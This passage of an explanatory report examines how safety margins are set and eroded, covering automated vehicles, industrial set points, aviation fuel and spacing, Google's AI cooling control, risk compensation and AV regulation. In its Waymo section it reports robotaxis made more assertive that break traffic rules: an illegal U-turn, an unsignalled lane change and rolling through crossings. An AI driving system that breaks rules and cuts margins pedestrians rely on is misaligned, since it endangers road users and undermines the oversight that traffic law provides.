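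*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment that varied a lead vehicle's appearance and behaviour separately. Participants followed a vehicle that looked either automated or ordinary and drove either like a machine or like a person, in all four combinations. According to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, the fitted models suggested that people kept shorter headways behind an automated vehicle and stopped closer to it.

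The truck study's own results were the opposite. Its 63 participants each drove on a simulated motorway where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other vehicles. As the share rose from 20% to 80%, the time that participants spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of their total following time. This does not necessarily mean that automated trucks make people more careful.

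But drivers did not change how they followed either kind of vehicle. They kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level. They spent 48% of their following time behind a truck when trucks were common, compared with 8% when trucks were rare. The average gap lengthened because there were more trucks to follow. All the trucks were automated and 15 m long, so the experiment also cannot show whether drivers kept back because of the automation or because a truck blocks the view.

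Average headways are shorter behind automated cars and longer behind automated trucks, but both results could occur if drivers keep roughly the same habits and meet different vehicles in different conditions. The averages therefore don't prove that people take advantage of automated cars or respect automated trucks.

### Copying a machine's gap

People may also learn a following distance from an automated car they are riding in. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. The analysis covered 28 drivers, who first followed a car manually on an urban road with a 40 mph limit. Automation then followed the car ahead for about five minutes at a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, before the drivers took back control. Each driver experienced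 both gaps, in an order that varied between drivers.

The drivers' average headway fell from 3.78 seconds before the automation to 2.7 seconds afterwards. Much of this drop may reflect practice, because the drive without automation always came first. The truck researchers varied the order of their conditions for this reason, noting that people can start driving faster and leaving shorter gaps as they get used to a simulator.

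Drivers shortened their headway by 1.25 seconds after riding at an automated gap of 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds after riding at 1.5 seconds. Practice cannot explain this difference of 0.35 seconds, which is about 6 m at 40 mph. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people get used to the gap they have just experienced. Automation also had a stronger effect when there was still a car ahead as drivers took over.

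The drivers did not seem to know they had moved closer to the vehicle ahead. Most considered the 0.5-second gap unsafe, and 92% said, correctly, that they had not kept the same distance afterwards. They left much more than 0.5 seconds, but still less than before. Drivers who played a game on a screen during the automated periods changed their following distance as much as those who were free to watch the road.

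Louw and colleagues conclude that automated systems should keep longer gaps so that drivers do not pick up unsafe habits. Their experiment only partly supports this, because even after experiencing the short automated gap, drivers left an average of about 2.5 seconds, more than British advice recommends and more than many people leave on real roads. The experiment also measured only a few minutes of driving. Earlier studies of adaptive cruise control had mixed results. Louw and colleagues cite one in which drivers followed more closely after using it, one in which experienced users kept longer gaps, and one that found no change.

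Of the studies of other people's behaviour, this one gives the most direct reason for longer gaps, and it applies to cars that sometimes hand control back to a person. A taxi whose passengers never steer has less need to set them an example. The Dutch test and the Waymo recordings show that people respond to an automated car and use its gap, but neither shows that a longer gap would make anyone safer. The truck study doesn't support any particular gap length.

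### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

The strongest practical argument for smaller margins comes from Waymo, which made its cars less hesitant in 2025. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that when a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo used to wait for the other to go. One regular passenger avoided using Waymos downtown, and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

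Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His colleague David Margines gave a safety reason, which SFist quotes from the San Francisco Chronicle. He said an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what other road users expect. He also said Waymo's data showed that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

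Both reasons concern other road users. A car that waits too long makes the drivers behind it wait, and some may swerve round it or run into it. Waymo's managers therefore use the idea of a shared margin to argue for less caution, while Alhuraish and colleagues use it to argue for more. Both can be right if the cars waited longer than people do at junctions but need more room than people leave when somebody cuts in.

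The argument from predictability supports moving towards the margins that people keep, because other drivers expect them, but it doesn't support smaller margins, however quickly the car reacts. One passenger told Bindley that Waymos now sometimes get closer to a car "than a human driver would", and if that is typical, predictability cannot justify it.

Some of the reported driving broke traffic rules as well as reducing the safety margin. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Bindley also describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop before its turn and then changed lanes without signalling. A resident had heard from a friend about another that slowed at a stop sign without stopping completely, though Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop. SFist reports that Waymos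 had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing, which many human drivers do although it is technically illegal.

Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents but said that traffic rules can conflict. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, so a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of the two rules. Most people would go round the truck, and Waymos now do the same. This conflict is a reasonable defence for crossing the line, but not for an illegal U-turn or an unsignalled lane change, where no other rule required the car to do what it did.

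Cutting a margin that people rely on can also unsettle pedestrians. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that he was taken off guard when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. The car may have calculated correctly that it could not hit him, but he could not know that. When a car stays still until a pedestrian reaches the pavement, it also shows him that it has detected him, and faster computation does not replace that signal.

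The crash data since then show no obvious harm. The IIHS comparison ends in 2024, before the change, so later evidence comes mainly from Waymo itself. After 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the same 82% reduction in September 2026, after 271 million miles.

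These totals combine the old driving style with the new, which could hide a recent deterioration, but the figures allow a rough check. Waymo was citing a total of 100 million miles when Bindley wrote in December 2025, so the 101 million miles between the two later reports all came after the cars had become more assertive. The overall reduction stayed at 82%, so the reduction over those later miles must have been between about 80% and 84%, allowing for rounding. This assumes that human drivers would have had injury crashes at about the same rate per mile throughout, though that rate may change somewhat as Waymo expands to new areas.

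The figures for serious injuries look even better but are much less certain. Waymo claimed a 91% reduction in 2025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's figure for the period up to March 2026 as 94%, or 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected. That works out at about three crashes, compared with an expected 50. With so few crashes, a difference of one or two would explain the whole change since 2025.

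Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe even as its crash rate falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

Waymo's record is therefore some evidence that its earlier margins were larger than safety required. It does not confirm Margines's claim that the assertive style made the cars safer, because Waymo updates its software regularly and other improvements could have offset new risks. It also provides little evidence about following distance. The changes that Bindley and SFist describe concern stop signs, crossings, lane changes and passing parked vehicles, and neither reports how far the cars now stay behind the vehicle ahead. A better test of Margines's claim would be whether other drivers now hit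 Waymos from behind less often than in 2021 to 2024, since hesitant driving should cause that kind of crash most often.

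## Whether a freed margin becomes safety or output in industry

Waymo gave up some of its cars' caution to get them through busy streets. Managers of factories, airlines and airports face a similar decision whenever better control would let them run closer to a limit without raising the calculated risk. Engineers can work out how much margin this frees, but somebody else usually decides whether to keep it as extra safety, turn it into output or split it. Most of the cases below involve conventional software or better data for human staff. The main case involving AI is Google's control of its data-centre cooling.

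### Moving the set point

A *set point* is the value that a control system tries to hold, such as a target temperature in a reactor. The actual temperature fluctuates around this target, so operators put the set point far enough below the limit that the fluctuations rarely cross it. When engineers install a better controller, their standard practice is to reduce the fluctuations and then move the set point closer to the limit.

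The reactor's operator stays ten degrees below the licensed maximum, assumed here to be 200 °C. The temperature has a spread (standard deviation) of 4 °C, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away and about one reading in 161 exceeds it. A new controller halves the spread to 2 °C. In the table, each extra degree is assumed to add 1% to output.

| Control and set point | Distance to the limit | Readings above the limit | Output |
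|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller, 190 °C | 2.5 standard deviations | 1 in 161 | 100% |
| New controller, 190 °C | 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 100% |
| New controller, 192.5 °C | 3.75 standard deviations | 1 in 11,000 | 102.5% |
| New controller, 195 °C | 2.5 standard deviations | 1 in 161 | 105% |

At 195 °C the plant breaks its limit as often as before and produces 5% more. Operators of American nuclear plants also chose extra output when they used better flow meters to raise their licensed power. Someone who wanted the whole gain as safety would stay at 190 °C. At 192.5 °C the plant gets half the extra output and breaches are about 70 times rarer than before, so a manager can get much more protection against ordinary swings by giving up a little output.

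The danger can differ even when the chance of crossing the limit is the same. When the temperature does cross the limit, the new controller's smaller swings carry it only about half as far. But if a cooling pump fails and the temperature climbs by one degree a minute, staff who start from 195 °C have five minutes before it reaches the limit, instead of the ten they would have had from 190 °C. The steadier controller doesn't make up for the lost time, because the temperature spread it narrowed never included pump failures.

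The higher set point also makes the plant depend on the controller continuing to work well. If a worn valve lets the spread return to 4 °C while the set point is 195 °C, more than one reading in ten will exceed the limit, about 17 times as many as before the improvement. *ARRTOC* (2023), a paper on choosing set points, warns about this. In its simulations, the set point with the highest calculated profit did not account for how well the controllers worked. The paper calls such a choice "wholly unacceptable" if the controllers degrade, which it considers likely.

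The predicted rate of breaches can be somewhat off even in a simulation with well-behaved errors. *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) raised two lower limits by three standard deviations and predicted that each quantity would fall below its original limit 0.125% of the time. One did so 0.10% of the time and the other 0.20%. The paper reasonably calls this close, but the second figure is nearly 60% above the prediction.

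Factories can tell whether an improvement went into safety or output from the *process capability index*, which they already record. The index is the distance from a process's average to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) gives 1.33 as the usual benchmark for a capable process. The reactor's index starts at 0.83. With the new controller, it doubles to 1.67 if the set point stays at 190 °C, but returns to 0.83 if managers raise the set point to 195 °C. The highest set point that would meet the benchmark is 192 °C.

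The same paper tested a learning controller on a process that heats and moistens its material. The existing moisture control had a typical index well below 1, and the new controller's predictions stayed much closer to the target. The new controller ran only in advisory mode, so its results are forecasts. Like the driver who follows at 1.4 seconds, a process that starts so far below the benchmark may have no surplus to turn into output.

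Some engineers want software to set the margin as well. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) simulated the production of an antibody drug. Without a margin, disturbances kept pushing the process over a limit on glucose. A fixed margin also cost money, because it moved the process too far from its best operating point. The paper therefore proposes learning the margin from live data and recalculating it continuously. But a margin learned in a calm month may be too small if the next month is rough.

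### Fuel beyond the required reserve

American rules require an airliner on a domestic flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, then an alternate airport if the weather makes one necessary, and then to fly for another 45 minutes. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, often add *discretionary fuel* beyond this minimum. It lets a crew wait out a storm instead of diverting, but the added weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel.

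Transport researchers including Megan Ryerson, Mark Hansen and Lei Kang have used airlines' records to estimate the cost of carrying extra fuel. *Fueling for contingencies* (2016) attributes about 1% of the fuel burned on each flight to unpredictability, and estimates that eliminating variation in flight times would save American airlines $120 million to $452 million a year on domestic flights. Better forecasts could achieve only part of that saving, because some delays come from thunderstorms whose location nobody can predict hours ahead. Another estimate, covering six large American airlines, put the yearly cost of carrying unused fuel at $59 million to $667 million, depending on the airline. This also overstates the possible saving, because the unused fuel includes the compulsory reserve that a normal flight still has when it lands.

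Some airlines give dispatchers a statistical guide to extra fuel. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* describes data from an airline that showed dispatchers two figures, SCF95 and SCF99, for the extra fuel that would have covered 95% and 99% of similar past flights. By the news-seller's rule, a dispatcher who loads SCF95 treats running short as 19 times as bad as carrying too much, and one who loads SCF99 treats it as 99 times as bad. A dispatcher who loads more than either figure may dread a diversion even more, or may not trust the statistics. She may also fear blame, since managers are more likely to ask her about a diversion than about unused fuel.

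Suppose the fuel needed for flights on one route varies with a standard deviation of ten minutes of flying. Covering 99% of flights then takes 23 extra minutes of fuel, and covering 95% takes 16. If better forecasts cut the standard deviation to seven minutes, 16 extra minutes is enough to cover 99%. The airline could then carry seven fewer minutes of fuel on every flight without making crews any more likely to need the compulsory reserve.

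An analysis of one airline's past flights found that machine-learning estimates could remove a substantial amount of unnecessary fuel at the same level of safety. Because the flights had already taken place, the analysis could not show how dispatchers or pilots would behave with less fuel on board.

A margin based on past flights covers some hazards that a formula, such as the one for safe following distance, leaves out, because the records include every delay that happened, even those with causes no engineer had modeled. It is weaker against trouble that affects many flights together. When a storm closes a busy airport, dozens of crews need their extra fuel at once and head for the same alternate airports. A margin calculated separately for each flight does not allow for the queue there.

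### Spacing between aircraft at Heathrow

Every airliner leaves a wake vortex, a trail of spiralling air that can roll a following aircraft. Controllers traditionally kept landing aircraft a set distance apart, depending on their types. *World first ‘Time Based Separation’ goes live at Heathrow*, from NATS, the company that runs air traffic control at the airport, reports that under this spacing a strong headwind could cut landings from the normal rate of about 40 an hour to 32.

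An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers 3.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds, so spacing aircraft 3.5 miles apart allows 40 landings an hour. Against a 28-knot headwind, an aircraft moves over the ground at only 112 knots and takes 112.5 seconds to cover the same distance, which reduces landings to 32 an hour. To keep the 90-second interval, controllers would have to reduce the spacing to 2.8 miles.

They could do that safely only if the wake was no more dangerous at the shorter distance. According to NATS's *TBS on track to save 80,000 minutes of delay at Heathrow*, NATS and Lockheed Martin spent five years studying the wakes of 150,000 aircraft and found that a wake breaks up much faster in a strong headwind. In March 2015 Heathrow began using *time-based separation*, which calculates the spacing from live wind measurements. Before NATS changed the spacing, it had measurements showing that the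 fixed distance was larger than necessary on windy days.

NATS's *The history of time based separation* (2025) reports 2.9 extra landings an hour on very windy days in the first year, and no increase in reported wake encounters or in go-arounds, when a crew breaks off a landing and tries again. NATS's earlier *Enhanced time based separation scheduled for arrival early 2018* reports an average gain of 0.8 landings an hour over all weather, and a 30% fall in both reported wake encounters below 6,000 feet and go-arounds caused by spacing. A fall from one year to the next is modest evidence, because NATS sells the system and pilots report only some of the wakes they meet. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the extra landings made flying less safe.

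This first change replaced one minimum with another. A later version dealt with the room that controllers add on top of the minimum. Aircraft slow down shortly before landing, and the one in front slows first, so the gap shrinks. If both slow from 160 to 140 knots at the same point, a controller who wants 3.5 miles between them at the end has to start with 4. In practice, crews slow down at different moments, so controllers leave more than that to be safe. International Airport Review's *Time based separation increases capacity by 1.4 landings at Heathrow* describes software that models how the gap will shrink for each pair. Controllers previously predicted this by eye, and the gain comes mostly from reducing their uncertainty.

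Heathrow's use of the freed margin depended on its cap on total flights, which stopped airlines from filling the new landing slots with new services. In 2025 the airport began to set the spacing for each pair of aircraft types instead of for six broad categories. International Airport Review's *Intelligent Approach delivers on time boost and carbon cuts* compares January to May of that year with the same months of 2024. Landings between 6 and 10 in the morning rose from 39.3 to 40.6 an hour, and the average delay fell from 5.55 to 4.46 minutes. NATS says the spare capacity also helped the airport recover from disruption. Differences in the weather may account for part of the change.

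A simple queue shows how much the cap matters. Suppose a runway can take 40 landings an hour and 38 aircraft an hour arrive at random, waiting about 14 minutes on average. If better spacing raises the capacity to 41, the average wait falls to about 9 minutes. If airlines then add one flight an hour, the wait returns to about 14 minutes. Passengers would have one more flight an hour to choose from, but the airport would be as easy to disrupt as before.

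### Cooling Google's data centres

Data centre operators tend to cool their servers more than is needed to prevent overheating. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. Two years later they let it control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. It discards low-confidence actions, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy within a list of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch the AI off at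 any time, returning control to conventional rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically goes into a neutral state.

The data centres' operators wrote the limits, and the company gave the AI a narrower range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. These percentages, reported by the companies that built the system, apply to cooling, not to the whole data centre's electricity.

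Much of the gain seems to have come from better choices within the limits. Operators had learned from the earlier system to spread the cooling load over more machines, and the new system learned to make colder water than usual in winter, when cold weather reduces the energy needed. Neither change requires running the servers hotter. A manager who assumes that every saving requires cutting a safety margin would miss these.

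Gamble and Gao also wrote that the limits would widen as the technology matured, to save more energy. This order is sensible because the operators gain months of experience before they give up any margin. But a good record inside narrow limits is only indirect evidence about wider ones, where the system would encounter temperatures and combinations of settings that it had seldom or never tried.

### Why the room may not last

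*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known account of how organisations lose safety margins without deciding to. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictures work as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have too much to do if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the accident boundary through many small adjustments that each seem reasonable.

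Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, so both fail together one time in 10,000. If staff stop maintaining one to save money, the chance of an accident rises a hundredfold, but nobody notices a difference on an ordinary day. Rasmussen thinks such defences decay this way when cost pressure dominates. In his analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people who dealt with cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking had each made savings in their own area, and none of them could see the whole operation.

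Rasmussen reads the court reports on the Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters as showing "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident". These cases all ended in accidents, and firms that kept their margins for decades under the same pressure do not produce court reports, so the cases show that drift happens but not how often. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The model was built from Rasmussen's own description, so the simulation is evidence that his account is coherent, but little evidence that drift is common.

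Rasmussen expected people to use up any margin that was added, and he thought that working near a visible boundary may be safer than demanding "excessive margins" that erode unpredictably. He preferred to show staff where the boundary is and let them practise coping near it. This gives some support to recalculation, as long as the people on site can see the result. If an AI system holds a reactor at 195 °C and the operators no longer know how close that is to danger, the plant is running on a small margin without the visibility Rasmussen wanted.

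David Woods, an American safety researcher, makes a broader claim, called the law of stretched systems in Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*. *Going Solid* (2005), an article on patient safety, credits the law to Hirschhorn and quotes it as "every system always operates at its capacity". When new technology brings an improvement, people stretch the system to use it. The article applies this to hospitals, where a full intensive care unit can hold up the departments that need to send patients there. Faster treatment would free some beds, and by this law the hospital would soon fill them.

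The law that a freed margin always becomes output is too strong. Heathrow has so far kept its shorter delays, and Google ran its cooling system within narrower limits than it had to. But in both cases somebody had restricted how the new capacity could be used, and Google had already announced that it would relax its restriction. The law works better as a prediction of what happens when there is no such restriction.

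Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, NASA officials claimed a safety margin that had never existed. The shuttle broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. On earlier flights gas had eroded some of these rings, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. Tests had shown that a ring would hold until the damage was a full radius deep, and the officials described this as a safety factor of three.

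The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this in an appendix to its report. He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its engineers cannot claim a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The rings were not supposed to erode either. The erosion meant that the designers did not understand what was happening in the joint, so they had no basis for saying how much worse the damage might be on the next flight.

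A run of successes makes this mistake easy. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but even if every flight had a one in 25 chance of losing it, there would have been a 38% chance of such a run. A plant manager could make the same mistake by concluding that the reactor's real limit is above 200 °C because it has reached 203 °C several times without damage. Unless somebody knows why the temperature went over 200 °C, those occasions are a reason to lower the set point.

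### Do people use up every safety improvement?

Rasmussen supported his account with evidence of *risk compensation*, people's tendency to be less careful when a new device makes them feel safer. If people always compensated in full, no freed margin would become safety. Researchers have tested for risk compensation most thoroughly with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can brake hard and still steer.

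*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the experiment that Rasmussen cites. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the new brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, though of different kinds. A forecast from German crash records had suggested that fitting the brakes to every car would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes. In a later phase, the researchers studied the drivers' behavior and identified six ways in which drivers cancelled out the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

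Experiments on closed tracks support part of this. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes one by Smiley and Rochford with 80 drivers. Drivers who had practised emergency stops with anti-lock brakes then drove faster than those with ordinary brakes, but drivers who had only been told about the benefits did not drive significantly faster.

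Mazzae and colleagues, working for the American road safety agency NHTSA, then looked for the effect on real roads. They measured cars' speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways, in dry and wet conditions, and used number plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. The difference in speed between cars with and without the brakes was not statistically significant anywhere, and they concluded that drivers do not compensate in everyday driving.

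That conclusion is a little too firm, because cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at all four sites. If the brakes made no difference, all four sites would differ in the same direction about one time in eight. But newer cars were also faster and are more likely to have the brakes, which could explain the pattern. The researchers did not measure following distance, and drivers who trust their brakes might follow more closely.

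Crash records suggest that antilock brakes have had mixed effects. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analysed American crashes from 1995 to 2007.

| Type of crash, passenger cars | Change with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 6% fewer |
| Crashes with another vehicle in which the car's driver was at fault | 17% fewer |
| Fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 13% fewer |
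| Fatal crashes in which the car left the road | 9% more |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | 34% more |
| All fatal crashes | About the same |

Kahane and Dang could find no convincing explanation for the increase in the fifth row. It could be explained by drivers speeding up on wet roads because they trust their brakes, but the Ohio drivers with anti-lock brakes did not go significantly faster on wet roads. The increase in fatal crashes off the road was 28% in the early 1990s, when many drivers did not know how to use the brakes. It fell to 9% after a campaign to teach them, which suggests that misuse caused at least some of the early harm.

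A safety device can also help less than expected without anyone becoming careless. In another NHTSA experiment, researchers pushed a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry road, 69% of them did not brake hard enough to lock the wheels or set off the anti-lock system, so having the system made no difference for those drivers.

Economists and engineers disagree about how general the effect is. Fred Mannering and colleagues studied drivers in Washington State over five years from 1992 and found that riskier driving cancelled the modest benefits of air bags and anti-lock brakes, according to Purdue News. Kahane reviewed later evaluations of seat belts, frontal air bags and electronic stability control, and found that their effectiveness had stayed quite stable. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and Kahane and Dang cite an estimate that it cut fatal run-off-road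 crashes by 36% in cars that already had anti-lock brakes. Drivers could have offset that improvement by taking bends faster, but most of it evidently remained.

People therefore don't always compensate fully for a safety improvement. They seem more likely to when they know about the improvement, can change how they work and gain something from doing so. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. Taxi drivers had more reason to respond, since they knew which cab they were driving and could earn more by driving faster.

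Industrial managers meet all three conditions more fully than taxi drivers do. They know how much steadier a new controller is because their engineers have measured it, they can change the set point in a minute, and they often bought the controller to increase output. Evidence that private motorists keep most of the safety benefit of stability control is therefore little reason to expect the same of a chemical plant or an airline.

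## Who may shrink a margin and on what evidence

A plant manager can usually raise a set point without asking anyone, as long as it stays below the licensed limit. If someone is then hurt, a court may still ask whether raising it was reasonable.

### When obeying the rule is not enough

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, obeying a statute usually counts as evidence of care but is not a complete defence. Legislators write minimums for ordinary cases, and a court can find that a careful person would have done more in a particular case. American vehicle safety law expressly provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone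 from common-law liability. There are exceptions, such as Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), in which the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of medical devices that have passed the strictest federal review.

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a lawsuit can rely on the Highway Code to help prove or disprove liability, although ignoring its two-second gap is not in itself an offence. Common practice is also evidence, but it doesn't settle liability. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried one. By the same reasoning, a company can't defend a short following distance only by showing that most drivers follow as closely.

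Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later proposed a test that resembles the news-seller's rule. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose a longer gap would cost a delivery firm $50,000 a year, and each crash costs other people $300,000. If the shorter gap causes one extra crash every ten years, the expected harm is $30,000 a year, and the firm may drop the longer gap. If it causes one every four years, the expected harm is $75,000 a year, and dropping the longer gap is negligent.

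Hand's test supports recalculating the margin, because a system that crashes less often leaves less harm for the margin to prevent. But the firm in the example would need decades of its own crash records to tell the two crash rates apart. It also has a file showing that it once used a longer gap and gave it up, and a claimant's lawyer would certainly seek that file.

The law is unsettled on whether courts should compare a driverless car with a prudent person or a prudent machine. A one-second gap might be careless for a person but ample for a car that responds in 0.3 seconds. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to avoid negligent driving as well as improve average safety. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would excuse those deaths because average safety had improved.

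### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Careful and competent driving is also the legal benchmark for people, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

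The principles are still a draft. The government published them in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed in September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The transport secretary will have to consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads.

The Act requires an outcome, which the draft turns into ten kinds of behaviour that officials can test before a vehicle goes on sale. One is to adapt to the road and the weather and "maintain safe margins". The draft gives no distances, so a maker could argue that a car that reacts faster can safely keep a shorter gap.

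Two other principles make that argument harder to make. They say that self-driving vehicles should behave in ways other road users understand, and should follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law. The Code only advises human drivers to leave a two-second gap, but officials could require it of self-driving vehicles, which would turn a margin beyond the rules into a rule. The draft does not make clear whether the government intends this, since its examples for the second principle are laws, speed limits, signs and road markings.

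The draft also says that if makers use human driving as a model, their data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules. That would exclude drivers who left extra room because they were typing on their phones, and perhaps some who follow too closely. The remaining drivers' gaps would still include an allowance for human reaction time.

*Automated vehicles* rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, and crash figures become available only after a vehicle has been allowed. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. The Autoware tests give reason to doubt this when the list of behaviours is short, because Autoware kept a very long gap and still hit most of the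 pedestrians who crossed in front of it.

*IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that a minister told MPs on 25 November that regulators will keep monitoring vehicles in use after approving them. The Institute of the Motor Industry complains that the draft rules set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles. This matters especially for a recalculated margin, because a badly refitted sensor could make the car's errors larger than its engineers allowed for.

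### Distances in one UN rule, outcomes in another

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that steer and control speed within a motorway lane. For speeds up to 60 km/h, it sets a minimum gap to the car ahead, which rises from one second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds. Later amendments allowed higher speeds, at which the system must follow the rules of the country it is in. The table compares the minimum with the gaps from the safe-distance formula, using the braking figures from the earlier worked example.

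| Speed | Machine needs (0.3 s response) | Regulation 157 minimum | Person needs (1.5 s response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.3 m | 6.7 m | 9.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 5.9 m | 15.6 m | 19.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 10.8 m | 26.7 m | 30.8 m |

The minimum following distance is more than twice what the machine needs and much closer to what a person needs. The regulation is stricter about cars that cut in. Suppose a car at 40 km/h moves in front of a system travelling at 60 km/h, after drifting visibly towards its lane for at least 0.72 seconds. The system has to avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 4.5 m. At that gap, a person who took 1.5 seconds to respond would hit the other car. Regulation 157 therefore keeps a roughly human following distance and uses the machine's faster reactions to improve safety rather than to shorten the gap.

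The UN's newer rules cover automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026. They are not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the main text, Regulation 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. Countries that belong to a different treaty, including the United States, can choose whether to write a parallel text into their own law.

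The outcome Regulation 185 requires is a system that is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free of unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the maker must present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, and report serious incidents once the vehicles are on the road. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general comparison that does not depend on the technology. Makers may compare their system with a model driver or test a list of behaviours, and the guidance does not presume that either approach is better. A maker could therefore justify a gap shorter than any careful person would keep, if the safety case showed that the system still met the required standard.

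The new rules also restrict excessive caution, since a system must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that a vehicle may still make others adjust their speed in normal ways, for instance by joining from a slip road or slowing for a traffic light.

An inspector can check a required distance with a tape measure, but a fixed figure can be wrong for the situation. Elli and Weast point out that the draft European four-second rule for lane changes requires no distance at all when both cars travel at the same speed. Required outcomes can be too vague. Elli and Weast also complain that the draft doesn't define "sufficient space" to the car ahead, so each developer could interpret it differently. Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles*, warn that without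 shared standards each maker will develop its own driving style, making the cars harder for other road users to predict.

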